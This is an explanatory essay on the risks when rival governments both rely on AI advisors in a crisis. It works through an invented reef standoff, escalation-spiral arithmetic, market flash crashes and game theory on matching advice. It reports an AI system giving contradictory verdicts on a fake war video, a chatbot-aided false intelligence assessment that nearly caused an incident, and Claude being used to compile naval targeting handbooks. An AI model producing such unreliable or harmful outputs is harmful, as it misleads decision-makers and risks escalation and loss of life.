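# When rival states both rely on AI advisors in the same crisis

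## What AI advisors do for governments in a crisis

An AI advisor is an AI system that assesses a situation or recommends actions to decision-makers. It is usually built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The American armed forces already use such systems to sift intelligence and propose targets, and they plan to use them for whole campaigns. When two rival states have AI advisors, each advisor analyzes moves that the other helped choose. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a crisis more dangerous, less dangerous, or not much different from what the leaders would have brought about by themselves.

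### A standoff at a reef

Two invented states, Ardia and Belland, claim the same reef. Ardia keeps a small garrison there and supplies it by ship once a month. Belland keeps three frigates nearby. One morning, while the supply ship is under way, a Belland frigate leaves its usual patrol line, closes to eight nautical miles and switches on its fire-control radar (which guides guns and missiles) for forty seconds.

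Ardia now goes through its decision loop, the repeated cycle in which a state observes its rival, interprets what it sees, chooses a move and acts. It receives a coastal radar track, a satellite picture, an intercepted radio call and a message from the supply ship's captain. AI software sorts these reports and flags the frigate's change of course. A duty officer checks the radar track by eye but not the radio call, because nobody on the shift speaks the language well enough. The officer then asks the AI advisor what Belland is preparing to do. The answer gives a 70 per cent chance that Belland means to block the supply run and mentions, further down, that the radar may have been part of a drill. Asked for options, the advisor returns four, and the top-ranked one is to send two destroyers and put strike aircraft on alert. The others are to turn the supply ship back, carry on with a coast guard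 escort, or telephone Belland's naval headquarters.

People make the decisions from this point. Ardia's president hears the list from the defence minister, meets the head of the navy for half an hour, and orders the destroyers out but keeps the aircraft at normal readiness. The destroyers' captains decide how close to sail.

Belland's loop begins when a satellite shows those destroyers leaving port. Until now Ardia has sent only coast guard vessels to the reef, so Belland's software flags the change, and an intelligence officer asks Belland's own advisor what it means. The advisor says the departure fits a plan to fortify the reef and push the frigates away. It has no data showing that Ardia's president turned down the aircraft alert, because satellites can't detect an order that was never given. The advisor ranks sending a fourth frigate and a submarine as the best reply, and the prime minister,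 who faces an election in five weeks, accepts the full recommendation. That evening Ardia's radar detects the frigate but not the submarine, which starts Ardia's loop again.

Each leader made a real choice, but from a list that someone or something else had drawn up. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that how an AI system presents information can lead a decision maker to escalatory conclusions, even when the system recommends nothing.

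*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts responded to an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They were offered an AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the underlying system and to weigh its proposals against the advice of human specialists, so the assistant gave them another opinion to consider, which took time. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, meaning that junior people might not dare to contradict it. The experts also found China's intentions hard to read when they could not tell whether a person or a machine was behind a given move. These are impressions from a single workshop rather than measurements, but its scenario closely resembles the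 one at the reef.

### Advisors, weapons and language models

Neither advisor in the example can fire a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself once someone switches it on, whereas an advisor's output has no effect until a person acts on it. But a system stops being an advisor if a government lets it act without human approval. Chivvis and Kavanagh also considered a hypothetical government that takes its people out of the loop in this way and tells its rival, to prove that it will not back down.

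SIPRI's researchers sort military decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, as Ardia's software did with the radar track. Predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do. The researchers are most doubtful about predictions of intentions. Software can work out where a ballistic missile will land because its path follows physics. There is far less to observe about a rival's resolve, and Ardia's 70 per cent figure is a guess about that resolve.

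A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It builds an answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likelier candidates, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Rewording the question changes the odds of each candidate, which may also change the answer.

Chatbots have already given inconsistent answers during a war. In June 2025, in the first days after Israel's air strikes on Iran, hundreds of users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, whether a video of a bombed-out airport was real. The video was fake, and NPR (2025) found that Grok's replies varied between "likely shows real damage" and "likely not authentic", sometimes within minutes. A defence ministry can reduce the randomness in its own system's answers, but it cannot as easily stop them from depending on how a question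 is worded. Ardia's duty officer, for example, had already half assumed that Belland was preparing something when he or she asked what Belland was "preparing to do".

### Escalation and stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation. In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly words up to all-out nuclear war. States can skip rungs or climb back down.

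States can also escalate without meaning to. In the usual terms, which SIPRI's researchers follow, a state escalates deliberately when it intends to, inadvertently when it does not expect its move to cross a line that matters to its rival, and accidentally when the move is a mistake or unauthorised. Ardia's president saw the destroyers as an escort, but Belland thought they crossed a line, so that step was inadvertent. If an operator switched on the frigate's radar by mistake, the crisis began by accident.

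Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. Belland's submarine weakens it. If Ardia's admirals learn of the submarine and believe it could sink both destroyers before they could fire back, waiting starts to look dangerous to them.

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. In an earlier book, Jervis argued that people see a rival's actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh draw on that book and suspect that AI will strengthen this tendency, because officials who trust the technology will read a malfunction as a decision. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik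 Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

Two naval staffs with paper maps and no AI could have reached the same standoff through the same steps, as others have in the past. It still has to be shown that AI advisors change how likely such a standoff is.

### Use in the United States

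In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the US Defense Department, which he heads and which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, aims to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure". A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

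There is some evidence of actual use, as well as orders. The department said that more than 1.3 million people had tried GenAI.mil within five months and had typed tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. That is perhaps a few dozen prompts each, and the figure does not separate crisis advice from routine office work. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to run commercial models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks too.

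The fullest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The military has confirmed a fairly modest role for AI in it. A spokesman for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson (2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*) that AI tools do the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He would not name the tools. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, went further in March, saying that AI helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) contrasts his remark with the stalemate that followed.

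The rest comes from reporters and their unnamed sources. Manson's sources identified the main tool as the Maven Smart System, a command platform made by Palantir that runs Anthropic's language model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s account that the two systems together produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, with coordinates and a ranking by importance, and cut weeks of battle planning to nearly real time. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the *Guardian*'s report that Palantir's system also recommends which weapon to use and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays a CNN report,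 also based on unnamed sources, that a false intelligence assessment prepared with a chatbot's help almost led American troops to board a Chinese ship that spring.

All of the reporting on Maven concerns advice to commanders about which targets to hit and which weapons to use. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. He also said that operators have very little time to review a proposed target, so a person may formally make the decision but give it little scrutiny. None of these accounts describes a president or a security council asking a model how Iran would respond. Some of their staff probably do, though this is an inference from how widely available GenAI.mil is.

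### Use in China

Much less is public about China, and more of it is doctrine. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 the Chinese leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technology throughout the armed forces, as part of its military modernisation. The paper's most concrete example is a project at Xi'an Technological University, where researchers used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. The project shows interest and some skill, but not that commanders take advice from AI.

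Chinese officials have described military AI as both important and risky. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In June, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, had warned a United Nations meeting that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation, and said that weapons should stay under human control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports both statements. It also cites Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher, who sees signs that both China and the United States are building AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Chinese doctrine makes it plausible that leaders would consult a model in a confrontation at sea, but nothing in this material confirms it.

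In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one principle, that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers only the last decision in a crisis, so Ardia and Belland could both sign it without changing any step they took at the reef. It also does not define control. Before the AI talks that Washington and Beijing planned for autumn 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asked for a shared definition. Without one, he wrote, each side could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy.

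### Both sides at once

No crisis has been publicly documented in which both sides relied on AI advice. The Iran war comes closest. *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that an Iran-linked account had used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on the US Navy from public sources such as ship transponders and captions on military photographs. If the sources on Maven are also right, people on both sides of the war were using the same company's model. But the Iranian material was an analyst's work, and *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (National Herald) reports that Anthropic could not say whether it fed into any operation. The American use was mostly targeting, and no leader on either side is known to have asked a model what the other would do next.

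There is no crisis to examine in which rival states both relied on AI advisors, so the debate draws on simulations, wargames and comparisons with other fields. One view is that two advised governments can push each other to escalate, either because each advisor keeps responding to moves the other helped choose or because both recommend the same risky move at the same time. A second view is that advisors built on related models make each government easier for its rival to predict, which makes fatal surprises less likely. A third is that leaders, their aims and the institutions around them decide how a crisis ends, whatever the advisors recommend.

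## The view that two advised sides can drive each other upward

When Belland's extra frigate reaches the reef, Ardia's duty officer asks the advisor again what Belland is preparing to do. Suppose the advisor now puts the chance of a blockade at 85 per cent, up from 70, because a state planning a blockade would send more ships. But Belland sent the frigate because Ardia had sent destroyers, and Ardia sent the destroyers partly because of the 70 per cent estimate. The earlier estimate therefore helped produce the evidence that raised the new one, and the radar data doesn't show that connection.

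A feedback spiral is a sequence in which each side's response provokes a stronger one from the other. Jervis described such spirals in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and contrasted them with the opposite danger, that an aggressive rival takes a mild response as a sign it can push further. Firmness helps against an aggressive rival but makes things worse with a frightened one, and a government in a crisis usually can't be sure which it faces. People who worry about AI advisors add that two systems can each give sensible advice when judged alone and still be unstable as a pair.

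### The arithmetic of a spiral

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a pioneer of weather forecasting, wrote equations for arms races in the 1930s. A simplified version of them shows how the instability arises. Let x be the size of Ardia's latest move and y the size of Belland's, on some common scale of ships, alerts and threats. Each side chooses its next move by a fixed rule:

x(next) = a·y + g

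y(next) = b·x + h

The numbers a and b are response ratios, each the size of a state's move divided by the size of the rival move it answers. A ratio of 0.9 means the state answers with a move slightly smaller than its rival's. The numbers g and h are standing grievances, meaning what each side would do even if the other did nothing.

In this example, both grievances are 1 and both sides start from calm, at zero. If both ratios are 0.9, each increase is smaller than the last, and the two sides level off at 10, where the rule gives 0.9 × 10 + 1, or 10 again. If both ratios are 1.1, each increase is larger than the last, and the exchange never levels off.

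| Round | Size of each side's move, ratios of 0.9 | Size of each side's move, ratios of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,164 |

After three rounds, the two crises still look similar enough that an official would have trouble telling which one he or she is in.

The product ab determines whether the exchange settles. A move of size x by Ardia adds b·x to Belland's answer, which adds a·b·x to Ardia's next move. If ab is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and Ardia ends up at (g + a·h) / (1 − ab). If ab is 1 or more, the exchange never settles. The grievances affect the level at which the exchange settles, but not whether it does.

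Because only the product of the two ratios matters, neither side can establish that its advisor is safe by testing it alone. Suppose Ardia's ministry tests an advisor with a ratio of 1.1 against a scripted opponent with a ratio of 0.8. The product is 0.88, the exchange settles with Ardia at 17.5 and the opponent at 15, and the advisor passes. Belland's advisor passes the same test with the same result. When the two advisors meet at the reef, the product is 1.21 and the exchange does not settle. Neither ministry could have found this in its test, because neither had the other's system to test against.

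An advisor can also change the ratio without anyone deciding to be more aggressive. Suppose both governments have a policy of answering at 0.95, so that the exchange would settle at 20. If each advisor overestimates the rival's moves by 10 per cent, each government actually answers at 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 while believing it still answers at 0.95. The product of the two ratios rises from about 0.90 to 1.09, and the exchange no longer settles. If only Ardia's advisor overestimates, the product is about 0.993 and the exchange still settles, but at roughly 282 for Ardia and 269 for Belland instead of 20.

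By the same arithmetic, advisors could also stop a spiral. Two governments that respond at a ratio of 1.05 would never settle on their own, but they would if their advisors reduced every reading by 10 per cent, which lowers the ratio to 0.945. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect advisors to overread. One plausible reason is that a defence ministry suffers far more from a missed attack than from a false alarm, so it will prefer a system that errs towards alarm. But human intelligence staffs have the same incentive, so an advisor makes a spiral more likely only if it overreads more than the people it replaces or persuades.

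### The $23 million book

Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that runaway interactions of this kind already happen between civilian programs. Their two examples are a book listed on Amazon and a stock market crash.

In April 2011, a researcher in the lab of the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen began checking the prices every day.

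Eisen found that the two sellers were basing their prices on each other's. In his account, quoted in Druett (2011), a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin to cover the cost.

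The product of the two numbers is 1.2684, so the prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten such rounds take $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, which matches the 18 April price of $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. Someone at profnath then noticed, and on 19 April its price fell to $106.23, AskWoody reports. Bordeebook's price soon followed, falling to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Nobody had bought the book at the inflated price, so the episode did no harm.

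Profnath always set its price at a ratio below 1 to bordeebook's, but the price still rose more than tenfold in ten days because bordeebook's ratio more than made up for it. A state that always answers with a little less than it received can likewise be one side of an upward spiral. In a post quoted in The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book* (2011), Eisen made the general point that all it took was two sellers adjusting to each other by factors whose product was greater than 1. He also noted that the programs had no built-in sanity check. Neither rule took account of the used copies at $35.54, whose price would have shown immediately that something was wrong.

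This spiral was also slow. Starting from $134.97, the two rules would need about 51 days to reach the peak, and on any of those days either seller could have checked the listing and stopped them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months reconstructing what had happened. According to their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent that day before they suddenly dropped another 5 to 6 per cent.

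The report's account of the collapse begins with one large sale. An investment firm, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses. It set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A limit like this normally keeps a big seller from swamping the market, because it slows the selling when few others are trading.

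High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon tried to sell. There were few ordinary buyers, so they sold mostly to one another, which the report calls "hot-potato" trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the worst 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13 p.m. The fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

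The sell program could not distinguish this churning from real demand. Volume rose as the same contracts changed hands again and again, so the program's target of 9 per cent of volume rose too, and it sold faster into a market with fewer real buyers. It completed the whole order in about 20 minutes. The feedback ran through trading volume, which both kinds of program affected and neither interpreted correctly. This makes the case a closer parallel than the bookshop to two AI advisors reading satellite pictures.

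At 2:45:28 the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds at CME, the exchange where these contracts trade, as Duffy (2010) told a Senate committee on CME's behalf. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Individual shares were disrupted more severely, with some selling for a penny and others for $100,000 before prices returned to normal at around 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme of these trades. The Dow Jones index closed down 348 points after falling nearly 1,000, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

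CME disputed the large sale's role. In a statement reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-Mini volume, and that the mood of the market had turned before the order arrived. CME may well be right that something else would have set off a fall on such a nervous day. But the case for feedback rests more on how the programs affected each other afterwards, and CME's objection does not affect the figures on hot-potato trading.

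A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity for a set time when some measure crosses a threshold. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers "established by monitoring authorities" with stopping the crash, which is only roughly correct. The American stock markets had market-wide breakers, but none triggered that day, according to the regulators' own list of lessons in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The pause that helped came from CME's safeguard on a single product, the E-Mini. CME Group told Congress that the E-Mini stopped falling at that moment, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account.

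### From flash crash to flash war

In a "flash war", automated systems on two sides escalate faster than people can control. Altmann and Sauer describe a severe political crisis in which swarms of armed drones from both sides operate close together. The software has a fraction of a second to determine whether the other swarm is attacking, and a swarm that waits may not survive. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the shooting. Nobody can test the interaction beforehand, because that would require both sides' software. They add that this kind of escalation would not occur against an opponent without such weapons.

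Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done the most to make the idea known. His CNAS essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) discusses the "battlefield singularity", Chinese military academics' term for a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares this to flash crashes in financial markets and notes that war has no good way to call a timeout. He also thinks more autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis more brittle. A commander can tell people to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will work out roughly what that means, but Scharre isn't confident that a machine would.

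Most of this literature is about weapons that fire by themselves. The earlier studies that Horowitz (2026) lists include his own "When Speed Kills", on lethal autonomous weapons and deterrence. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* works through five scenarios in which the United States brings such weapons into a confrontation. Scharre himself expects it could take several decades for combat to become too fast for humans to control on a large scale. An AI advisor that gives a president four options is much milder, and the argument needs an extra step to apply to it.

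The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* supplies that step. Its three authors, one of them a serving US Army battalion commander, imagine a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the border strip between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, the commander can't verify the report or consult existing plans, so he or she approves what the system suggests, and the system in effect sets the response ratio. The paper also notes that human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling as prices fell, so putting people into a loop doesn't necessarily calm it.

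Their explanation of why an advisor would recommend escalation is weaker. They assume that a military system aims above all to win, and compare its choice to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying no matter what the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated. That may describe software built to win an engagement, but it doesn't obviously describe a language model, which has no battle to win and whose top-ranked option depends on its training and on how an officer words the question.

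### How far a crisis resembles a market

The most obvious difference between the reef and the stock exchange is pace. Trading programs responded to each other in thousandths of a second, whereas Ardia and Belland took most of a day to exchange one move each. But slowness alone gives little protection. The Amazon rules ran only once a day and still drove the price to $23 million, because their owners weren't watching. At the reef, a president, a defence minister and the head of the navy were all watching, which is a better reason than pace to doubt the comparison.

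States also act in whole steps, since Ardia can't send a fraction of a destroyer. Suppose each side has three ships at the reef, neither has a standing grievance, and each rounds its response to the nearest whole ship. An advisor that overreads by 10 per cent then does no harm, because 3 × 1.045 is 3.135, which rounds to three. But if cautious admirals always round up, 3.135 becomes four ships, four become five, and the fleets grow by one ship each round. With accurate advisors, the same admirals would have stayed at three, because 3 × 0.95 is 2.85. Rounding can therefore remove a small error or greatly enlarge it, depending on how much caution people add to the advice.

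The response ratios don't stay fixed during a crisis. Leaders may answer small provocations in full but hold back as war comes closer, so the ratio drops as the moves become more dangerous. A public humiliation or an approaching election could raise it. The model also puts a radar signal, a submarine and a missile strike on a single scale, although a government will treat the first death as different in kind from any number of ship deployments.

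Governments can also talk to each other, which the two booksellers never did. Ardia's four options included telephoning Belland's naval headquarters. If Belland had explained that the forty seconds of radar were part of a drill, the overreading might have ended there. Either government could also stop on its own, as profnath did. That worked on Amazon because bordeebook's rule followed prices down as well as up. A rival state might respond with similar restraint, or it might use the time to bring up more ships, which is the danger Jervis contrasted with the spiral.

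In other respects, markets are safer than military crises. CME ran the computer that matched every buyer of the E-Mini with every seller, so its pause stopped everybody at once and gave nobody an advantage. Altmann and Sauer point out that rival states have no such authority above them. Some traders also profit from ending a crash, because they can buy at low prices and wait for the recovery. A naval standoff has no equivalent trade. The exchanges could also cancel the trades made at a penny and at $100,000, whereas a missile strike on a ship can't be undone.

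The two market cases prove that two reasonable rules can interact to produce a runaway spiral. They don't show how often this happens, let alone the response ratios of governments that take AI advice. The closest thing to a measurement so far comes from simulated crises between models.

### Less time to decide

Those who take flash war seriously answer the point about slowness by arguing that military competition is steadily removing it. Altmann and Sauer recall that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, from causes such as sunlight reflecting off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Officers had time to double-check and find the mistake because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Armed forces that gain an advantage from acting faster have a reason to give up this time for checking, even if they would prefer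 to keep it.

American officials have acknowledged the pressure. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except in areas such as cyber defence where people are too slow. He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed. Hegseth's preference for speed over perfect alignment suggests that competing on speed has since become American policy.

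In the response-ratio model, if both ratios are 1.045 and grievances are left aside, the moves double in size about every 16 rounds. If a round takes a day, leaders have more than two weeks to notice that each answer is larger than the last and to ask why, but if it takes ten minutes, they have less than three hours. Shorter rounds don't let a cabinet meet, question its information or telephone the other side any faster.

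Faster analysis doesn't have to produce faster moves, however. If a staff can make sense of a radar track in two minutes instead of an hour, it can spend the other 58 minutes thinking. Scharre accepts that there is a legitimate case for AI in nuclear warning because it could give decision-makers more time and better information. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop also took longer because they had an assistant to question. How a government uses the saved time probably depends on how stable the crisis already is. If Ardia's admirals fear that the submarine is about to attack, they will want to use those 58 minutes to act first.

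## How matching advice on both sides can cause a collision

Mirrored advice, in which separate advisors give both sides of a crisis the same recommendation, can cause harm in a single move. A feedback spiral takes several rounds, so someone can stop it between rounds.

Suppose Ardia's next supply ship is due at dawn, and the only way to the reef is a narrow channel. Warships need all night to get into position, so both governments must give their orders by midnight, and neither will see the other's choice until morning. Each can press or hold. To press, Ardia would send the supply ship through with destroyers alongside, and Belland would place frigates across the channel. To hold, either side would stay back for a day while diplomats talk.

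### A game of Chicken

Game theorists call this kind of choice Chicken, after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In this example, each side gets 3 points if both hold. If only one presses, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both press, the ships meet in the dark, one of them fires, and both sides get 0.

A government does best to press if it is sure its rival will hold, and to hold if it is sure its rival will press. Suppose instead that it thinks its rival will press with probability p. Pressing then gives it 4(1 − p) points on average, and holding gives it 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/3. If each side presses with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its own probability, and this is the game's mixed equilibrium.

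Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets such probabilities as each player's uncertainty about what the others will do, so they can describe cabinets that don't choose at random. On this reading, Ardia thinks that on about a third of mornings Belland's advisor sees a good time to press, but Ardia can't tell which mornings.

If the two recommendations are independent, both sides press 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, or once in 9 mornings. If the advisors effectively share one draw, so that whatever leads one to recommend pressing also leads the other to, both sides press once in 3 mornings, and it never happens that only one side yields. For cases in between, let r be the share of mornings on which a single draw settles both recommendations. The chance of a collision is then r/3 + (1 − r)/9.

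| | Independent (r = 0) | Half shared (r = 0.5) | Fully shared (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| One presses, the other holds | 44% | 22% | 0% |
| Both press | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| Average points for each side | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

Matching produces more quiet mornings as well as more collisions, but the collisions cost more than the quiet mornings gain.

The threefold increase depends on the points chosen here. If each side presses with probability q, independent advice leads to a collision with probability q² and fully shared advice with probability q, so matching multiplies the risk by 1/q. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each player loses 10 points in a crash. In its mixed equilibrium, each side presses 1 time in 10, so independent players crash once in 100 games, and players who share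 a random draw would crash once in 10. Matching therefore raises the risk by a larger factor in crises where a collision would be so terrible that each side rarely presses.

### The same odds or the same draw

Two governments that use the same model don't necessarily get the same advice, because its answers are partly random. If two copies each have a one-in-three chance of recommending "press" and choose independently, the result is a collision on one morning in nine, on average. A ministry that reduces the randomness to get consistent answers also makes its advisor more likely to agree with a rival's copy. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that two users who send the same message to the same algorithm, with no randomness, get the best possible result in a game that rewards matching and the worst possible result in one that rewards differing.

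They also ran an experiment in which 16 language models and 301 people had to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of one model agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for people. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and ranged from 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Raising the randomness setting helped the copies to differ, but people remained better at it. Naming a city is very different from ordering out destroyers, but the models often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, and the copies then picked the same obscure answer.

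### Unrecognised and recognised matching

So far neither government has known that its advice matched its rival's. This unrecognised matching is the dangerous kind. Ardia can't discover it from its own records, because its advisor recommends pressing on a third of mornings whether or not Belland's does the same.

Matching is recognised when both sides know about it. If Ardia and Belland are certain they will make the same choice, neither can hope to press while the other holds. They get 3 each if both hold and 0 each if both press, so both should hold. Recognised matching therefore removes the risk of a collision, which matching had tripled when it was unrecognised. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a related suggestion that leaders could ask their own AI how a rival would respond, expecting the rival's AI to give similar advice.

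However, the match has to cover the leaders' final decisions as well as the advice. Suppose Ardia's president knows only that both advisors have recommended holding. Belland will then probably hold, so the president can get 4 instead of 3 by ignoring the advice and pressing. If Belland's prime minister reasons the same way, both leaders press and the ships collide despite the advice. If both advisors recommend pressing, each leader is instead tempted to hold and get 2 rather than 0. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a leader may treat his or her own choice as evidence of the rival's.

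Kundu and colleagues model degrees of similarity between these extremes using b, the chance that a rival would change its plan in the same way if you changed yours. Applied to the points at the reef, their method has each side press with probability (1 − b)/(3(1 + b)). This is 1/3 when b is 0, 1/9 when b is 0.5, and just under 2 per cent when b is 0.9. It falls to zero only when b is 1, which is the case of exact copies.

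The researchers also told five models how similar their opponent's decision-making was, then had them play Chicken. Without this information, the models typically swerved about 90 per cent of the time. With almost any similarity score, they usually swerved every time, although Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes pressed on at scores below 80 per cent. At a score of zero, Gemma 4 31B pressed on every time, which makes sense if a complete opposite can be relied on to swerve. The researchers took only ten samples per setting and stated the scores without measuring similarity. In a related game, some models cooperated more even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, so a model may act on a match that doesn't exist.

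### Signals that give the two sides different roles

Correlated advice can also prevent collisions. Suppose a mediator whom both capitals trust picks one of three plans with equal probability: both hold, only Ardia presses, or only Belland presses. The mediator privately tells each side only its own part. If Ardia hears "press", it knows that Belland has heard "hold", so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. If Ardia hears "hold", Belland is equally likely to have heard "hold" or "press". Holding then gives Ardia 2.5 on average and pressing gives it 2, so it obeys in this case too.

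If neither side can gain by disobeying a signal while the other obeys it, game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, an idea Aumann introduced in 1974. At the reef, the mediator's plan rules out collisions and gives each side an average payoff of 3, compared with 2.67 from independent choices. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) go through one of Aumann's examples, where private signals raise each player's average payoff from about 4.67 in the best ordinary equilibrium to 5. They add that the vast majority of people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to establish why.

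Two identical advisors could be safe if both relied on some visible fact that marked one side as the one to give way. Ships already use such a signal. When two motor vessels cross, international rules require the vessel that has the other on its right to keep clear and the other to keep its course and speed, so the captains act differently even though they follow the same rule.

Without such a fact, identical agents tend to get in each other's way. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, identical agents that saw the same kitchen went to the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredients that station needed. The paper's remedy is to work out a division of labour from the scene.

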